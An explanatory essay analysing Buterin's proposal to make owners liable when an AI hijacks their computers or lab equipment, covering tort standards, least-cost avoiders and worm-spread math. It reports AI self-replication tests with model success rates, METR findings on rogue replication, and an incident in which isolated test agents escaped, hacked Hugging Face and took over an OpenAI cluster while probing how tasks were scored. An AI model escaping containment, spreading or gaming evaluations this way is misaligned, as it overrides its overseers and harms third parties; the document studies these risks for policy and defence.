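# Making owners liable when their equipment is hijacked, as an incentive to secure infrastructure against AI

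## The proposal and the decisions it leaves open

Owner liability for hijacked equipment is a proposed legal rule. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system breaks into someone's computers or laboratory equipment and uses them to cause a catastrophe, the owner or operator would have to pay for the harm. The rule is meant to give owners a reason to secure their equipment beforehand. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed it in his essay *d/acc* (5 January 2025). He described it in two sentences and did not draft it as a law.

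### How Buterin arrives at the rule

The 2025 essay follows up on *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), which called for deliberate choices about which technologies to develop, since the pursuit of profit alone would not lead to the safest ones. Some people in AI safety replied that there might not be time for this. They argued that AI could match human abilities within three years and far surpass them three years later, in which case governments would also have to slow dangerous work down. Buterin found this the most compelling objection, so he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the critical moment perhaps five years away.

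Buterin begins with two worries about AI regulation. The first is that rules go out of date. SB-1047, a bill debated in California in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very strong model for about $6 million. The second is that militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. Liability deals with the first worry, because a court can assess the damage regardless of what the model cost, but Buterin admits that it does nothing about militaries.

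That leaves the choice of whom to sue. Buterin lists three usual targets: the users of an AI, the deployers who offer it to users as a service, and the developers who build it. He favors users most, because they decide what the AI does. A user who might have to pay for the results would prefer an AI that responds to instructions at every step over one that acts on its own. Holding users liable also puts less pressure on companies to keep their code secret or surveil their customers. The classic objection is that users may be poor or anonymous, leaving nobody able to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin thinks people overstate this, since the average customer of an AI company does have money and would demand products that carry little legal risk. But he accepts that somebody with resources needs a reason to take care. Deployers and developers are the obvious candidates.

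Buterin also raises the "under-explored" idea of holding other parties liable because they are more certain to have money. His example is the "owners or operators of any equipment" that an AI "takes over", for instance by hacking, while causing a catastrophe. His other reason is that the rule would push people to secure the whole world's infrastructure, "especially computing and bio". He includes biology because he sees a plague as one way an AI might take over the world, along with hacking computers and persuading people. The rule would cover a laboratory with a networked DNA synthesiser as well as a data centre.

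These reasons conflict somewhat. A cloud company can pay large damages, but for the incentive to be as broad as Buterin wants, the rule must also cover households and small firms, and most of them cannot pay that much.

### Defensive accelerationism

Buterin recommends the rule as "very d/acc friendly". D/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, is his name for a position between speeding up all technology and slowing it all down. Its full form is decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He thinks people should build faster but favour technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, especially those that do not require giving a central authority more power. Examples are air filters that stop an epidemic and software that is hard to break into. He links defence to decentralisation by arguing that free and decentralised societies do well where defence is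 easy (he often cites Switzerland), whereas people end up ruled by the strongest where attack is easy. He also distrusts safety plans that depend on a powerful centre, because the centre can itself be the source of the danger.

Owner liability fits this position because it strengthens defence without an agency that tells everyone what to install. Each owner decides how to secure their own equipment, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason to do it. If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a more forceful measure, industrial AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies sign off every week, so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Owner liability relies less on central authority, but a court still has to decide who pays and, under some versions, how much security is enough.

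The rule also addresses a gap that Nielsen (2023) noticed in the first essay. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, he wrote that d/acc did not explain how to make safety and security "relatively more profitable". Markets supply too little of both because they are partly public goods, meaning that much of the benefit goes to people who have not paid for it. Nielsen mentioned a price on carbon as an example of a correction. Owner liability would similarly put a price on insecurity, although Buterin does not present it as an answer to Nielsen.

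He describes both liability and the chip scheme as stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He also warns against "putting liability everywhere", since small innovators need to be able to work without fear of being sued. That warning applies to his own proposal, because "any equipment" includes theirs.

### The basic concepts, in one example

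Suppose a small accounting firm mounts an internet-connected camera over its front door and never changes the factory password. An attacker logs in and installs a program that adds the camera to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one party. Some weeks later, the attacker uses 50,000 such devices to flood a regional ambulance dispatch system with traffic until it stops working, which is called a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack. The system is down for six hours and several patients die. The firm notices nothing, because its camera keeps working throughout.

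The firm's weak password has hurt other people and cost the firm nothing. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. If, to use invented numbers, securing the camera takes $50 of staff time and lowers the expected harm to strangers by $100, it is worth doing for society as a whole. But the firm would spend $50 and gain nothing, so a firm that considers only its own finances will not do it.

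Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue for compensation. The families of the patients could in principle sue the attacker, but the attacker may be abroad or impossible to identify. If the attacker is a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of its developer and operator, it is not a legal person and has no assets. The families' lawyers will therefore look for someone they can find who also contributed to the harm, such as the accounting firm.

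Whether the firm must pay depends on the liability standard. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the families would point to the factory password. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. In the simple case with the invented numbers, either standard changes the firm's behaviour. Strict liability makes the firm bear the $100 of expected harm, so the $50 precaution is worth buying. Negligence has the same effect if courts regard that precaution as reasonable, because spending the money then frees the firm from liability. If an attacker gets into a camera that the firm had secured properly, however, the families recover money from the firm only under strict liability.

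### Published responses

Few people have discussed this idea in print, and nobody seems to have published a detailed legal or economic analysis of it. CryptoSlate's news report *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks* quotes the sentence about owners and operators.

The nearest parallel in property law is *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), which deals with AI systems that nobody can trace to an owner. It suggests that when a malicious one is running on a private server, the law could assign control of it, including ownership, to the server's owner, who can switch off the machine or remove the drives even if the AI is encrypted. Buterin's rule also relies on the owner's physical control of the hardware, but it is meant to work earlier, by making the owner keep the AI out. The paper also discusses a bounty for whoever first captures or eliminates such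 an AI, which would reward defence rather than penalise the lack of it, as Buterin's rule would.

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly focused on the companies that build or use AI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the creators of AI to be liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is close to a negligence standard. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. The debate has not settled whether to blame the company that built a model or the business that used it. As Stanciuc describes the two bills, neither is aimed at the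 owner of a machine that an AI has broken into. In the same article, the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes for a human and leave nobody liable under current law. Owner liability would fill part of that gap.

Buterin later objected, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), to the plan of letting a few supposedly responsible AI companies race ahead of everyone else. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises his alternative as open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, but does not mention liability.

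### What the wording leaves undecided

A lawmaker enacting the rule would first have to decide which harms it covers. Buterin writes of "some catastrophically harmful action" and gives no threshold. A six-hour failure of ambulance dispatch that led to several deaths may fall well short of what he has in mind. A high threshold would keep the rule narrow and rarely used, but an owner could then ignore it for decades without consequence, and the first court to apply it would do so in the aftermath of a disaster. Including smaller harms would produce regular cases that insurers could use to set prices, but the rule would then cover much ordinary computer crime.

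Buterin mentions only hijacking by an AI, which leaves open whether owners would also be liable when the hijacker is a person. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites press reports of similar break-ins by AI from Google and Meta. But the accounting firm's camera may record only that someone or something entered the correct password from a foreign address. Often both a person and an AI will be involved, with a criminal giving an AI agent a target and leaving the rest to it. If only AI hijackers count, two neighbours with the same camera and the same bad password could face entirely different bills, depending on whether a person or an AI broke in. "Takes over" is also vague. Buterin gives hacking only as an example,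 so the phrase might also cover an AI that rents a server with a stolen credit card or persuades a technician to run a job.

"Owners or operators" can be several parties. The landlord might own the camera while a security company runs it over the accounting firm's internet connection. Economists would look for the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which could be the manufacturer. Buterin does not mention manufacturers, or say how the owner's share of liability would relate to that of the AI's user, deployer or developer when they can also be taken to court.

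He also doesn't say whether liability would depend on fault. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post about companies that deploy AI, argues for strict liability: if the party best able to prevent a harm pays regardless of fault, it will spend money on reducing the harm and not on paperwork that makes it look blameless. The argument depends on correctly identifying that party, which is more plausibly a company that runs an AI than a firm whose camera an AI has broken into. If the standard is negligence, someone has to define reasonable care for a camera. One way is a safe harbour, which protects owners from liability if they have taken a listed set of precautions. The list would have to be short enough for an accounting firm to follow and demanding enough to stop a capable AI, and it may be impossible to write one that is both.

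The families would also have to show that this camera took part in the attack, and the court would have to decide how much the owner of one device in 50,000 owes. An equal division would make each owner's share trivial. Under joint and several liability, the families could collect the entire loss from any single defendant, probably the richest one they could find, however small its part. Most of the other owners would be judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay what a court could order. In a real catastrophe, that would be true of nearly every company in the world. Unless the money comes from somewhere else, such as insurance or a public fund, the threat of liability stops growing once the damages are enough to bankrupt the owner.

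Finally, "any equipment" has no obvious boundary. Buterin singles out computing and biology, but delivery vans, warehouse robots and water pump controllers are equipment too, and someone who hijacks one of them can injure people without first attacking another computer.

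## What hijacked machines give an attacker or a rogue AI

A hijacked machine can give an intruder cover and traffic, computing power, or access to other systems. Whether the same liability rule should apply to a camera, a laboratory computer and a data centre depends on what an intruder can do with each.

The accounting firm's camera supplied traffic. Any device with an internet connection can send data to a target, and it can also relay other people's messages so that they appear to come from the device's owner. Neither job takes a powerful machine, so the number of devices matters more than the power of each one. Attackers do not always have to break in, because some cheap TV boxes arrive from the factory already infected.

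Computing power matters more to a rogue AI than to a human criminal, because the AI cannot run without it. Large language models need graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and few household devices have one good enough to run these models.

The access an intruder gains depends on what the hijacked machine is connected to. A technician's laptop at a water company may be slow, but it holds passwords and can connect to the pumps. Hijacked vehicles and industrial controllers also provide access, since an intruder can use them to act on the physical world.

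Lawmakers should therefore focus on millions of cheap devices if they want to stop floods of traffic, on GPUs if they want to deny a rogue AI a place to run, and on what each machine can reach if they fear sabotage. Buterin's rule concerns catastrophes, which could involve all three, though not equally.

### Why a router can relay for a model but not run it

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers its developer set during training, and a computer has to hold them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes (GB). A data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold that and has 26 GB left for the text the model is working on. A home router has perhaps half a gigabyte, about a hundredth of what the parameters need, so it cannot run the model. It can still forward questions to a model elsewhere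 and carry out the instructions that come back.

Storing the parameters less precisely helps a little. At 4 bits each, the same model usually loses some quality but takes 13.5 GB, which fits in a good gaming computer. Even at one bit each, it would take 3.4 GB, far too much for the router. The best models anyone can download are much larger. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts them at around 1,000 GB, which would fill 13 of those GPUs.

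### Two tests of AI that spreads by itself

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, around a downloadable model small enough for one GPU. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, a mixture of Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. Each had common weaknesses of the kind found in real company networks, which the researchers had put there on purpose. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time, without human help. On average the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. (The researchers also write that it exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure seems to come from dividing by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm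 identified.)

The worm used machines differently because of the model's memory needs. On a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed its own copy of the model. A weaker machine sent its queries to one of the GPU machines and served as a base for reaching further targets. An infected camera therefore adds no computing power, but it may give the worm access to a new part of the network. Because the model ran on stolen hardware, each new infection cost the attacker nothing, and no AI company could stop the worm by closing an account.

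The 61.8 per cent figure does not estimate how far such a worm would get in a real company. Every machine had a weakness to find, so the result may overstate the danger in practice, although the researchers also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured a similar ability model by model in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. They told each model to break into a server and set up a working AI model there, and counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own parameters, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The table gives the results for the first target server. Its last column, calculated from the paper's totals,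 counts refusals as failures.

| Model | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
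| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Refusals would protect the public less than the last column suggests, since an attacker can ask again or retrain a downloadable model to comply. However, the targets were easy, as each server had one simple flaw and no further defences. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how the models would do against a well-run data centre, but they rose quickly, with the Claude models going from 6 to 81 per cent between the releases of May 2025 and February 2026.

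In these tests, breaking into a machine was often easier than transferring tens of gigabytes to it and getting the software to run. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained full control of the target in 81 per cent of the attempts that it did not refuse, but produced a working copy of itself in only 13 per cent.

When a model did copy itself successfully, the copy could do the same. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B, given a single instruction on a server in Canada, copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each server had an 80 GB GPU, consistent with the memory calculation.

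### How many machines have to be secure

Owner liability might help stop a worm even though it would never persuade every owner to secure their equipment. Suppose each infected machine would infect *R* others if none were protected. If a share *p* of all machines is immune, that share of the attempts fails, and each infected machine infects only *R*(1 − *p*) others. The outbreak dies out when this number is below 1, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. For *R* = 3, more than two thirds of machines must be immune. Epidemiologists use the same formula for vaccination.

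Small differences around the threshold have large effects. With 70 per cent of machines immune and *R* = 3, each infection causes an average of 0.9 more, and an outbreak that starts with one machine ends after about ten infections in all. With 60 per cent immune, each infection causes an average of 1.2 more, and the 20th round infects 38 times as many machines as were infected at the start. Owners who take precautions therefore also protect people who take none, which is a good argument for a broad incentive, even one that many owners ignore.

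But the formula assumes that a machine is either immune or not. This was roughly true of older worms. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on flaws its makers chose in advance, so fixing those flaws stopped it. But the worm that Guan and colleagues built examines each target, works out an attack to fit, and tries another if that fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every machine has five possible ways in and that owners have closed each one with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others. If a worm can use only one way in, 80 per cent of machines are immune, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so the worm dies out. If it can use all five, a machine is immune only if its owner has closed every one. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so each infection leads to about two more. To make two thirds of machines immune again,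 owners would have to close each way in with a probability of about 92 per cent, or 98 per cent if there were 20 ways in. The real effect is probably smaller, because people who fix one flaw tend to fix others too, but a worm that can use more ways in would still be harder to stop.

A machine that is safe from a worm can also become vulnerable when a new flaw is discovered. In the Toronto-led experiment, the worm exploited three flaws published after its model's training had ended, because it could read security notices while running. WannaCry struck months after a fix for its main flaw was available, and many machines still lacked it. An AI that starts using a flaw within days of its publication leaves owners much less time to install a fix.

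Precautions still help against an adaptive worm, but having one particular fix installed becomes a poor measure of whether a machine is safe. Owners can also lower *R* by dividing their networks so that an infected machine can reach few others, which helps even against undiscovered flaws.

### How much computing power hardening can deny

An AI could get computing power without hijacking machines, by renting or buying GPUs with money it had earned or stolen. Some providers already let software agents pay for GPU time in cryptocurrency. Checks on customers' identities would hinder such an AI, but better server security would not, because a paying customer is given access. An AI that pays with its own money has presumably not taken anything over in Buterin's sense, so his rule would not apply.

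In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a wider threat it calls rogue replication. This means that an AI can acquire the resources it needs to run independently of people, keep them and avoid being shut down. Stolen computers are only one source of those resources. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it thought rogue replication by OpenAI's models was very unlikely over the following six months if progress stayed on trend, mainly because AI agents were too unreliable. An AI hiding from the police and fraud investigators has to carry out complicated operations without giving itself away, and the agents of the time still made catastrophic errors at simple jobs such as stocking a vending machine.

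A few months later METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness to increase substantially in the coming months. Running unnoticed inside a company that already pays for the GPUs is easier than surviving outside it, so this finding is not quite a reversal, but it suggests that the first equipment a rogue AI takes over may belong to its developer.

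Better security could greatly reduce the number of machines available to an escaped AI without getting rid of the AI. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Suppose a million machines worldwide could each run one copy, and liability persuaded the owners of 99.9 per cent of them to shut the AI out completely. The AI would still have 1,000 machines. If it needed many copies working at once, the reduction might determine whether it could do serious damage.

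The task is easier than it looks from those numbers because, according to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. A small number of operators could therefore deny a rogue AI most of that power. But smaller clusters are spreading, and better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given level of ability. Barnett also thinks that a catastrophically dangerous model could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down once it had begun to spread on its own, and that even switching off the global internet might fail. Security therefore has to be in place beforehand, and Buterin's rule at least gives owners a reason to act early.

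### Who would have been liable for the Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how hard it can be to identify the liable owner or operator. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had no direct internet connection but escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the exercises were scored.

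The agents gained access to several parties' systems. On 9 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and kept it as a base for later attacks. The next day an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet. The agents then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

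The agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, so they didn't need to steal computing power. They gained access and cover from other people's systems. OpenAI found that they used one account on an outside service to relay their traffic and another to store their data.

Under Buterin's wording, nobody would have owed anything, because the intrusion was not a catastrophe. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models or datasets that users download. But if the agents had gone on to shut down a hospital network from the servers they controlled, and patients had died, the families would have looked for an owner or operator to sue.

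OpenAI fits that description because the agents took over its package server and its research cluster. But it also built the models and was using them, so a court could hold it liable without a rule about hijacked equipment, and California has sued it. There is also evidence of fault. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed after the server was rebuilt.

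Modal ran the cloud platform, and its customer ran the application that the agents broke into. Buterin's wording could cover both and doesn't specify how to divide liability between them. The customer could probably have fixed the vulnerability more cheaply, but Modal is easier to find and may well have more money.

The users who left their credentials in public view would probably owe nothing, because a login is not equipment in the ordinary sense. Yet their carelessness helped the agents get in, and keeping a password private may have been the easiest precaution available to anyone involved.

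Hugging Face operated the servers in the hospital example and was also the main victim. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the families first and then try to recover the money from OpenAI. Under negligence, it is not obvious who would win. Hugging Face could argue that the agents had used flaws nobody knew about. The families might point out that the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, and that Hugging Face improved its alerts only afterwards, so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

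### Which machines to secure first

For a liability rule aimed at catastrophes, the most important machines are those that can run a capable model: data centres, university clusters and company servers with good GPUs. The accounts that control them matter just as much, because a stolen cloud password can be more useful to a rogue AI than thousands of hijacked cameras. If these machines and accounts are secure, an escaped AI has fewer machines to run on, although it may still be able to rent a server.

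Machines that give access to many others deserve almost the same attention, even if they have little computing power. OpenAI's package server mattered because of its internet connection, not its processor. Administrators' computers also deserve this attention, as do servers that distribute software to thousands of customers and computers that control dangerous physical equipment, such as the equipment in Buterin's example of a laboratory that can make DNA.

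Household routers and cameras matter less individually. They cannot run a large model, and an attacker who loses one can easily find another. In large numbers, they can still supply traffic for attacks and hide the attacker. A single device can also be dangerous if it shares a network with sensitive machines. An accounting firm's camera, for example, is a greater risk on the same network as the payroll server than on its own connection.

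This ranking eases the conflict between holding liable the owners who can pay and giving every owner an incentive to secure their equipment. The operators of large GPU clusters and software services are mostly companies with money and security staff. A lawmaker concerned only with keeping computing power from a rogue AI could start with them and lose little by leaving households out. Leaving households out would matter more if the lawmaker also wanted to prevent attacks like the one on the ambulance service.

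## Choosing who should pay

Buterin's rule makes the owner of hijacked equipment pay. Whether that is the right choice depends on what each party could have done about the hijacking and how much it would have cost. A camera's owner can change its password, for example, but the manufacturer could have given each camera a different password, and the internet provider can disconnect a camera once it is being used to attack people.

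### Two tests from accident law

The idea of the least-cost avoider comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. If the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for it, that party will compare the damages with the price of the precaution and choose whichever is lower. Where a court cannot tell which party that is, Calabresi would put the loss on whoever can most easily get that party to act. For example, a camera manufacturer can negotiate with its software suppliers, but a patient waiting for an ambulance cannot negotiate with 50,000 camera owners.

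The Learned Hand formula tests whether a particular party took enough care. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank after other people had adjusted its mooring lines. Its owner had left nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner should take a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of an accident multiplied by the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*. The owner had to bear part of the loss even though others had set the barge adrift. Someone whose computer a hacker has taken over is in roughly the same position.

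In practice, the important quantity is how far the precaution reduces *P*. Suppose that spending $5,000 a year lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected saving is $10,000 a year, so a court using the formula would call it careless not to spend the money. Several parties can be careless in this sense at once, whereas Calabresi's test compares them with each other.

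### Six candidates

The attacker could prevent the harm without spending anything, by not attacking. But *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) points out that attackers are almost impossible to trace and usually can't pay for the damage even when identified.

Equipment owners control the passwords, the updates and what else is on the network. The New Republic reports that the security expert Daniel Geer wants users to bear the costs of the insecure code they run. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop that computer from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

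Manufacturers can fix a whole product line with one design change, but *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) argues that they lack a reason to, because consumers bear most of the harm from bad software. Anderson gives an example from banking. American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, whereas British customers had to prove the bank wrong. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security. The comparison supports making whoever controls the system liable. For a camera, that could be the manufacturer or the owner.

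Sometimes it is cheapest to protect the victim. An ambulance service can buy a single filtering service that blocks floods of traffic from any number of hijacked cameras. But other potential targets would have to buy filtering too, and people cannot buy much protection against an engineered plague.

AI developers can monitor their models, isolate them during tests and train them to refuse to hack. These measures work best while the developer controls the model, because attackers can retrain a model they can download.

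Lichtman and Posner favour holding internet providers responsible to some degree when a subscriber spreads a virus or secures a computer so badly that someone else takes it over. A provider controls the point where a subscriber's traffic enters the public network, so it can block malicious code and help to identify the sender. Lichtman and Posner leave open whether the standard should be negligence or strict liability.

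One objection to holding providers liable is that they earn little from any one customer and would drop the risky ones. Lichtman and Posner reply that sellers in competitive markets always earn little from a marginal sale. The real problem is that subscribers also benefit friends, merchants and advertisers, so society loses more than the provider does when a subscriber goes offline. They compare this to restaurants, which bring customers to neighbouring shops, though nobody suggests that cities should stop enforcing the health code for that reason. They propose a tax break or subsidy to keep those subscribers online. That would work, but if a legislature imposed liability without the subsidy, households with old equipment could lose their connections.

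Another objection is that customers would stop protecting themselves if providers did it for them. Lichtman and Posner answer that drivers remain liable even though pedestrians can also take care, and that courts adjust the damages when a pedestrian was careless.

Truth on the Market's *Decorative Safe Harbors* describes how the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed a billion-dollar copyright verdict against the internet provider Cox. Under the ruling, a provider of ordinary internet access is not liable merely because some subscribers pirate films or music. The case concerned copyright, not security, but it suggests that making providers liable for hijacked cameras would need a new statute.

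Lawmakers can hold more than one of the six liable. In *Information Security and Externalities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that the software company, the person who wrote the attack tool, the attacker and the network's owner should each bear some of the liability. Truth on the Market's *Twitter v. Taamneh and the Law & Economics of Intermediary Liability* similarly refers to liability for the "party or parties" best placed to deter a harm, provided that the social costs of imposing it are not too high.

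### A hundred thousand cameras and one GPU cluster

All the figures in this example are assumptions. A company has sold 100,000 cameras, and attackers who hijack them cause $1 million of expected harm to strangers each year, or $10 per camera. Three parties could do something about it:

- The manufacturer could make a fix for $1 per camera a year that prevents 90 per cent of the harm.
- Each owner could secure a camera completely with $10 worth of time a year, but only 30 per cent would do it.
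- The internet provider could quarantine the 20,000 cameras that are infected in a typical year, at $3 each, which would prevent half the harm.

Suppose a firm has a cluster of GPUs powerful enough to run a capable AI model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a rogue AI takes it over and uses it to cause $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year. For $150,000 a year, the firm could put the cluster on a separate network, require a second form of identification at login and have staff check for unauthorised jobs, which we assume would prevent 80 per cent of the harm. The chip manufacturer could add security features for $300,000, but they would prevent only 10 per cent, because the manufacturer doesn't know whom the firm has authorised to use the chips. The internet provider could look for suspicious traffic for $40,000, but this would prevent only 5 per cent,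 because most of the traffic is encrypted.

| Equipment | Who acts | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit | Cost per $1 of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Manufacturer | $100,000 | $900,000 | $800,000 | $0.11 |
| Cameras | Owners | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Cameras | Internet provider | $60,000 | $500,000 | $440,000 | $0.12 |
| GPU cluster | Owner | $150,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,450,000 | $0.09 |
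| GPU cluster | Chip manufacturer | $300,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 | $1.50 |
| GPU cluster | Internet provider | $40,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $0.40 |

For the cameras, the provider would spend the least, but the manufacturer's fix would prevent more harm and cost slightly less per dollar of harm prevented. The owners are the worst choice, because getting all of them to act would take $1 million of their time to prevent $1 million of harm, for no net gain.

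Having the provider act as well may be worthwhile, depending on how many cameras are still infected. After the manufacturer's fix, $100,000 of expected harm remains, and a quarantine would prevent $50,000 of it. If the fix has also reduced infections to 2,000 a year, the quarantine costs only $6,000. If 20,000 cameras are still infected, it costs $60,000, which is more than the harm it prevents. The owners' precautions would still cost $300,000 but would now prevent at most $30,000 of harm.

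The manufacturer loses its advantage if it has gone out of business or cannot update cameras it has already sold. The provider would then be the best choice. Owners also differ from the average. The expected harm from a camera on the same network as a water company's pumps may be far more than $10, in which case its owner should spend the time securing it.

The firm that owns the GPU cluster does best in the example because it knows who should be using the machines and can shut everyone else out. Its precautions would yield a larger net benefit than the provider's even if they prevented only 11 per cent of the harm instead of 80 per cent. The probability of a catastrophe matters more, and nobody can currently estimate it with much confidence. At 1 in 10,000, the precautions would cost $150,000 and prevent $160,000 of expected harm. At 1 in 100,000, they would cost far more than they saved.

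A firm might not act even on a good estimate. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that liability alone gives companies a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses instead of paying for precautions. The firm may also be unable to pay $2 billion, which would weaken the incentive further.

### When several parties have to make an effort

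The examples treat each precaution as one party's decision, but the security of a shared system often depends on several people. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models this with two people who each choose how much effort to make. Person *i* makes an effort *xᵢ* at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. The probability that it works is *P*(*F*), where *F* combines their efforts, so person *i* expects to gain *P*(*F*)*vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*. Extra effort increases *P*, but by less and less. Varian considers three ways of combining the efforts:

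- Under total effort, *F* is the sum of the efforts, as when two companies search a shared network for intruders.
- Under weakest link, *F* is the smaller effort, as when an intruder can use whichever of two doors has the worse lock.
- Under best shot, *F* is the larger effort, as when only the best of several backups matters.

In the total-effort case, the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free-rides. Suppose a hospital would lose $100,000 if a system failed and pays $5,000 per unit of effort, while a software supplier would lose $5,000 and pays $1,000 per unit. Let the chance of failure be *e*⁻ˣ, where *x* is their combined effort. Each is willing to work until the chance of failure falls to its cost per unit of effort divided by its loss, which is 5 per cent for the hospital and 20 per cent for the supplier. The hospital therefore spends about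 $15,000 and the supplier spends nothing.

If the supplier also had to pay for the hospital's loss, it would have $105,000 at stake and would spend only about $4,700 to reduce the chance of failure to about 1 per cent. Varian proves more generally that the person with the lowest cost of effort should face a fine equal to everyone else's losses, which gives mathematical support for making the least-cost avoider pay.

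However, Varian warns that this doctrine is correct only in rather special circumstances. In the weakest-link case both people have to make an effort, but if one must compensate the other in full, the other has no reason to make any. Strict liability therefore fails in general, but Varian shows that a negligence rule can work. If the court sets the required level of care correctly, neither person gains by doing less as long as the other meets it.

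A flood of traffic from hijacked cameras is close to the total-effort case, because its size depends on how many cameras the attacker controls. A firm's GPU cluster can be a weakest-link case. If the firm's staff and an outside contractor both have administrator passwords, an AI needs to steal only one password. Making the firm pay for all the damage would then leave the contractor with too little reason to be careful.

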